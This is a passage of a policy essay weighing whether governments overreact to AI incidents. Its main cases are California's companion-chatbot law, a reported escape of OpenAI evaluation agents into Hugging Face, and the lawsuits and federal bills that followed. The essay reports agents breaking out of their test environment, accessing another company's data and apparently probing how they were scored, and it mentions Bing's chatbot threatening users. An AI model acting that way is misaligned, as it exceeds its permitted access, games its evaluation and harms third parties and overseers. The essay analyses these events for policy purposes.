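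The government largely took the agencies' side. In a letter to parliament of 12 June, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026), state secretary Eric van der Burg promises a phased approach that gives priority to preventing discrimination. The ministry will also study whether a specific statutory basis would protect citizens better, so a new law is still possible.

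The letter is more reassuring than the evidence justifies. It warns against generalising from the study, but states that in the practice examined, meaningful human involvement always comes between selection and decision. Drouen and colleagues relied on what agency staff told them and did not check how the tools worked in practice. They also did not question the people the software selects. On the eight questions, the government has taken side effects and existing policy seriously but has not yet heard from all the relevant parties. The safeguards are still being developed, so there is no result to judge.

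### California's law on companion chatbots

California's SB 243 applies to companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can meet a user's social needs. It followed the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on the platform Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October and later backed the bill. In August 2025, while the legislature was still considering the bill, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death that April. Both families alleged that a chatbot had contributed to their son's death.

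Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might be misled. They must also have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

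California did not make this decision within days, so it was not a reflex in that sense. The state's legislative committees publish an analysis before they vote on a bill. It normally covers existing law, the positions of supporters and opponents, and the cost to the state, which addresses several of the eight questions. Legislators also narrowed the bill by dropping a requirement for outside audits and a ban on reward features that encourage heavy use. But these analyses do not usually estimate what companies will have to spend or how many deaths a measure might prevent, so the response is weakest on the questions about effectiveness and about costs and benefits.

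Operators do not have to send their first annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention until July 2027. The reports will count referrals to crisis services, but a rise could mean either that operators were recognising distress more often or that more users were in distress. The law's effect on deaths may never be measurable with any confidence, because suicide among teenagers has many causes and the numbers in one state are small. Under the Dutch test, SB 243 is not an overreaction if the legislature is judged to have weighed it sufficiently, even if the law fails. That judgment depends on how much the two questions that the legislature left largely open matter.

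### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to California's complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents were involved and the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be to find out how the evaluation was scored. The direct damage was small, and people were alarmed mostly because a leading company had lost control of its own systems.

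OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Two days later, a Democrat and a Republican introduced a bill requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Stan (2026) linked the bill to the break-in in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* and reported that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The speed fits the risk regulation reflex, but introducing a bill does not commit the government to act.

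The US government had also begun to act before July, so later proposals for outside checks were not simply a product of the incident. In June, an executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). In the same week, members of both parties published a 269-page bill that would require twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*).

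#### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th and sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. It also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, then told investigators of more than 80. The state is seeking court orders to end the practices, repayment of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation.

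If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to about $200,000 for each of the two defendants, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, but the court-ordered changes California seeks could matter far more than the fines. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That is a fair point about the limits of the remedy, because an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public.

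The lawsuit's timing fit the Dutch advice well, because the state investigated before it acted and a judge will hear both sides before imposing anything. Nobody can tell what the suit will achieve, or what its drawbacks will be, until the judge rules.

#### The federal accord and the bills

The White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry on 29 September, ten weeks after the disclosure. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of its goals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are due to hire outside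 auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Four weeks is a short time to choose an auditor for systems that few outsiders understand. Because companies can leave the accord, it is easy to correct if it works badly, but it may also change little. Advocacy groups had already made this criticism of earlier voluntary commitments in a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They wrote that the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts required a strong response, and called for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. There is thus a strong lobby for intervention, as there was in the Dutch overreactions.

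By 4 December Congress had three more substantial proposals before it, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Distinctive features | Sponsors' references to the incident |
|---|---|---|
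| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Clear allusions, without naming OpenAI or Hugging Face |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | A probable allusion in an earlier article by its sponsor |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | None in the main sponsors' published remarks on the original bill |

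Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors, makes the clearest allusion. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), she complains that companies write their own rules while their models escape from test environments and hack other companies. Fellow sponsor Don Beyer refers to "recent AI incidents", while Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, mentions none. Senator Adam Schiff, who later introduced the MONITOR Act, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". The original FRONTIER Act appeared on 23 July, the same day as the kill switch bill, and its sponsors' remarks in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) concern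 catastrophic risk, clear rules and American leadership.

The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act closely matches what happened in July, when one company's models harmed another. The power to limit how fast capabilities grow goes much further. There may be good reasons for it, but the sponsors would need more than a break-in during a badly isolated test to justify it. In their announcement, they don't estimate the costs or how much any of the measures would reduce the risk, but they do invite experts to criticize the text before it is final. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the proposal's biggest problem, given the pace of AI development.

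Under the Dutch test, a bill is not a measure until it passes, so none of the three bills can be an overreaction yet. Congress still has time to answer the eight questions, starting with what each bill would add to the June order, the September accord and the laws California is already using against OpenAI.

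## Whether the warning against overreaction fits AI

Congress can use the eight questions to find what it has overlooked, but they don't settle whether lawmakers should worry more about doing too much or too little. The Dutch programme focused mainly on the danger of doing too much. Some critics of AI regulation share that concern without using the Dutch term.

### The case for holding back

Bronwyn Howell comes close to describing the reflex. She studies technology regulation and is a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. In Pethokoukis and Howell's interview *Regulating AI* (2024), she calls the flurry of activity on AI rules a "safety valve" for politicians under pressure to do something. In AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), she compares such rules with a British law on early road locomotives.

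The Locomotives Act of 1865 required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead of a moving locomotive with a red flag, which kept the vehicle to walking pace. Howell writes that the law lasted until 1896 and failed in three ways. It denied people the benefit of faster travel. It guarded against a danger lawmakers knew from runaway horses, although a driver can control an engine more easily than a horse. It also got road users used to the man with the flag, so they misjudged how fast a vehicle could go once he was gone. Howell says many more people came to harm as a result, but cites no figures. Howell thinks regulators now risk the same mistake by treating generative AI like older data-analysis software, whose behaviour engineers could predict much better.

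The act told the flag bearer to warn riders and to help horses pass, which suggests that its drafters were also thinking of horses frightened by the engine. That was a reasonable concern in 1865, two decades before petrol cars. The rule may have suited its first years and then stayed in force after the machines its drafters knew had been replaced. Such laws do not always last, however. Vermont passed one in 1894 and repealed it two years later. The example is therefore a better argument for revisiting early rules than for having none.

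AI rules can become outdated quickly. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, examines SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Analysts projected that the cost of that much training would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. Once the cost fell below $100 million, the law would no longer have covered new models of the size that worried its sponsors, even though they would be no safer.

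The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and regulates the riskier ones more strictly. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that important parts of the act don't follow the risks. Ebers objects that the act considers the harms of AI systems but not their benefits. Some medical software, for example, is more accurate than the alternatives, but nobody can fully explain how it works. EU rules on medical devices let a manufacturer show that the benefits outweigh this drawback, but it is unclear whether the AI Act does. The act also classifies many systems by the field they are used in, so a tool that only finds duplicates in a dataset can fall under the stricter rules unless the provider documents why it is harmless.

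CCIA Europe, a technology trade group whose members stand to gain from lighter rules, supported Ebers's research. But Ebers also finds the act too weak in places, such as its treatment of robots that talk with elderly people but don't count as medical devices, and thinks officials can repair the act's faults through guidelines and standards. The act wasn't a hasty response to an incident. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. If Ebers is right, a law can take three years to negotiate and still rest on an incomplete comparison of costs and benefits.

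### How much safety is there already?

The Dutch argument about diminishing returns assumes that earlier measures have removed most of the danger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives some idea of how far AI is from that point. It lists 15 measures that would help governments learn about AI risks, such as registering advanced models and reporting incidents, and checks which ones seven jurisdictions had in February 2025. The EU had nine in full and five in part. The United States had one, a government AI institute. California has since passed SB 53, which covers reporting critical safety incidents involving the most advanced models.

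Pethokoukis and Howell point out that even without special AI rules, consumer protection, product liability and negligence law already apply. Howell adds that Stanford researchers counted only 123 harmful AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number compared with how much AI is used. However, such a count depends on what companies disclose, and California alleges that OpenAI kept most of its losses of control from the public. A low count of past incidents is also weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster or of systems with new abilities.

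US steamboat laws show what early rules can achieve when a technology is still dangerous. In 1838, after a boiler explosion on the *Moselle* left about 150 people dead or missing, Congress required inspections but didn't define what counted as safe. Accidents continued, and in 1852 Congress passed a much more detailed law 33 days after the wreck of the *Henry Clay*. It required inspectors to test boilers using water pressure, and pilots and engineers to hold licences. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* credits this law with making the industry safer, although enforcement stayed weak and the *Sultana* disaster of 1865 killed more than 1,700 people. Congress acted fast both times, but in 1852 it had 14 years of experience with a vague law.

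Medical device manufacturers already face strict rules, so diminishing returns are a good reason for caution about adding more for AI in their devices. That reason is weak for the most capable general models, where first measures may still bring large gains. Pröpper and colleagues' list of 43 forces also includes growing risk, as a pressure that leads officials to act before things get worse. A growing risk can cause haste, but it can also be a sound reason to act.

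### False alarms and missed alarms

The warning against overreaction also assumes that false alarms usually cost more than missed ones. The bird at the feeder shows when this is true. Flying away costs 100 calories, and staying carries a 1 in 100 chance that a predator eats the bird. If being eaten counts as a loss of L calories, staying costs L/100 on average. Flight pays when 100 is less than L/100, which means whenever L is more than 10,000 calories. The general rule is to act if

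C < p × L

where C is the cost of acting, p is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. The rule assumes that acting removes the danger completely. If it only lowers the probability from p to q, the right-hand side becomes (p − q) × L. A flight that only halved the bird's danger would pay only if the loss exceeded 20,000 calories.

People who fear an AI catastrophe often reason this way, since an enormous loss can justify an expensive measure even when its probability is small. But nobody knows p. If the bird's true risk were 1 in 10,000, fleeing would be worthwhile only if the loss exceeded a million calories. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from human-level AI because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate.

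Uncertainty about the risk isn't automatically a reason to wait, though. Suppose the bird thinks that 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely to be the true risk. The average is about 1 in 200, so fleeing is worthwhile if the possible loss exceeds roughly 19,800 calories. But two sensible people can give the two possibilities different weights and reach opposite conclusions. They can use the rule to identify what they disagree about, but not to resolve it.

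It also shows the value of better information. If the loss is 50,000 calories, the uncertain bird should fly, because staying loses 252.5 calories on average and flying uses only 100. If it could first learn the true risk, it would still fly at 1 in 100 but stay at 1 in 10,000. In the second case, staying loses 5 calories on average, 95 fewer than flying uses. That case comes up half the time, so the information saves an average of 47.5 calories. The information only helps if the bird gets it before the predator arrives.

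A flight also lasts only seconds, whereas a law may last for decades. A permanent rule is more like leaving the feeder for good, which means losing far more than 100 calories. C is lower when a government can easily undo the measure, and L is higher when nobody can undo the harm.

### What the public is asking for

The Dutch researchers thought that politicians exaggerate how much safety the public wants. But public concern about AI in the United States is real. In surveys, more Americans are concerned than excited about it, among both Republicans and Democrats.

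But general concern isn't support for any particular measure. Someone uneasy about AI may be worried about jobs, schoolwork or human survival, and a compulsory audit of advanced models would do little for the first two. A general question about concern also doesn't show what the person would give up. A more useful survey would describe a measure, state its likely cost and offer an alternative. The Dutch surveys suggest that this matters, since many people changed their minds when they had to decide as if they were the government.

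Many voters are worried about AI, but a politician who treats that worry as a mandate for a licensing system, or for the SAFE AI Act's possible limits on capabilities, is drawing the inference that the Dutch researchers warned about.

### When waiting is the mistake

Casper and colleagues worry about the opposite error, underreaction. They draw on Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's history *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) to describe how industries delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels by insisting that the evidence wasn't good enough. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues compare these statements with a 2024 letter from members of Congress who opposed an AI bill in very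 similar wording.

Similar wording doesn't prove that the risks are similar. The dangers of tobacco and fossil fuels also turned out to be real, so these cases can't show how often a demand for more evidence was right. By 1965 the US surgeon general had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing existing evidence, whereas comparable evidence doesn't yet exist for many AI risks.

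Casper and colleagues make a better argument about why the evidence doesn't exist. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also hard to measure, and a good record can mislead, as the space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before it exploded. A government that waits for evidence may wait a long time, because the companies that could supply it have little reason to.

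They answer the charge of overreaction by saying that their first proposals are mostly rules for gathering evidence. They separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They argue that poor understanding can justify postponing a ban but is a reason to introduce registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. To the objection that such rules will lead to stricter ones, they reply that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers.

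This largely answers the Dutch concern, since most of these measures would help a government with the eight questions. But the government would still need to weigh the measures themselves. Casper and colleagues call the downside of compulsory registration practically negligible but don't estimate its cost. An outside assessment of every advanced model would cost more than registration. Another of their proposals would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which could affect who pays damages.

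### Loosening in a hurry

In autumn 2025 the European Commission announced that it would revise the AI Act, parts of which did not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, followed on 8 July 2026. It postponed the rules for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Philip Haynes notes in *EU AI Act implementation*, a post for the research project ALFIE, that it also made some rules stricter, such as those on intimate deepfakes made without consent.

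The delay came partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The first standard appeared only in October 2026. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser report that commentators also saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the revision. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the act overregulates and complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only buy time.

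Pröpper and colleagues apply their test only to measures meant to reduce a risk, so relaxing a rule can't be an overreaction in their sense. It can still fail in a similar way if a government gives it little thought and the harm it allows outweighs the costs it saves. The missing standards show that the EU looked at how existing policy was working. But it signed the change only 25 days before the first of the postponed rules would have applied, and time pressure is one of the nine forces linked to overreaction. Nobody can know yet whether the delay was worth it, because that depends on what high-risk systems do to people before December 2027.

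The revision also shows a problem with the Dutch test, which treats quick amendment as a sign of a bad result. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser see amendment as necessary for regulating a technology that keeps changing. They are right in general, and a test that counts every correction as a failure would give governments a reason to keep bad rules. In this case, however, the EU postponed the main high-risk rules before anyone had to follow them, so it learned that the standards were late but not whether the rules work.

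### Acting quickly and weighing carefully

A government can act quickly and still weigh its decision if it settles some matters, such as who will investigate, before an incident. International aviation rules require investigation of near misses as well as crashes, and investigators look for causes without assigning blame. An AI investigator with the same duty could give lawmakers an account of the facts before they choose a measure. The ministers waited for such an account after the Dutch wind turbine fire. An investigation need not be slow, since METR published its findings on the Hugging Face break-in the month after OpenAI disclosed the incident. People may speak more freely to investigators who aren't trying to punish them, but a no-blame inquiry can't replace a lawsuit such as California's.

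Governments can also decide in advance which incidents require an immediate response. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs international attention and tested them on ten cases. By these criteria, five cases warranted escalation, two an alert and three no international response. Under their scheme, a developer's loss of control triggers escalation even if nobody has been harmed, much as a single smallpox case triggers a report to the World Health Organization.

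Existing AI rules mostly take effect only after harm occurs. Gomez and colleagues found that the theft of a model's weights, the files that contain the trained system, counts as a critical incident under SB 53 only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. They also point out that some harms build up without any single incident. For those, they suggest measuring the normal level and responding to sharp changes, as banks do with fraud. The crisis referrals that chatbot operators must report under SB 243 could eventually provide such a baseline.

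The scheme has had only a small trial, run by its designers, and it classed an alleged plot to make the poison ricin as needing no international response, so thresholds can miss serious cases. The scheme decides only who must be told about an incident, which is much easier to settle in advance than the contents of a new law. This limit is useful because a false alarm does less damage if it automatically triggers an inquiry than if it automatically triggers a ban.

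When a government has to act before it knows enough, it can limit how long the measure lasts. A useless rule costing €10 million a year would waste €20 million if it expired after two years, but €310 million if it lasted 31 years, as the red flag law did. The Dutch container checks and Italy's suspension of ChatGPT both ended once companies had changed their behaviour. However, companies may put off expensive safety work if they expect a rule to lapse.

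A review date keeps the rule in place but commits the government to examining it. Officials must start collecting data for the review when the rule takes effect. Under SB 243, the first reports are not due until a year and a half after the law took effect, so an earlier review would have little official data. Legislators must also decide what happens if the review leads to no decision. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser observe that rules tend to persist even when the evidence points to a change, which is a reason to let an expensive rule of doubtful value expire unless legislators renew it. It makes more sense to keep a cheap reporting duty, or a safeguard against irreversible harm, unless legislators vote to end it.
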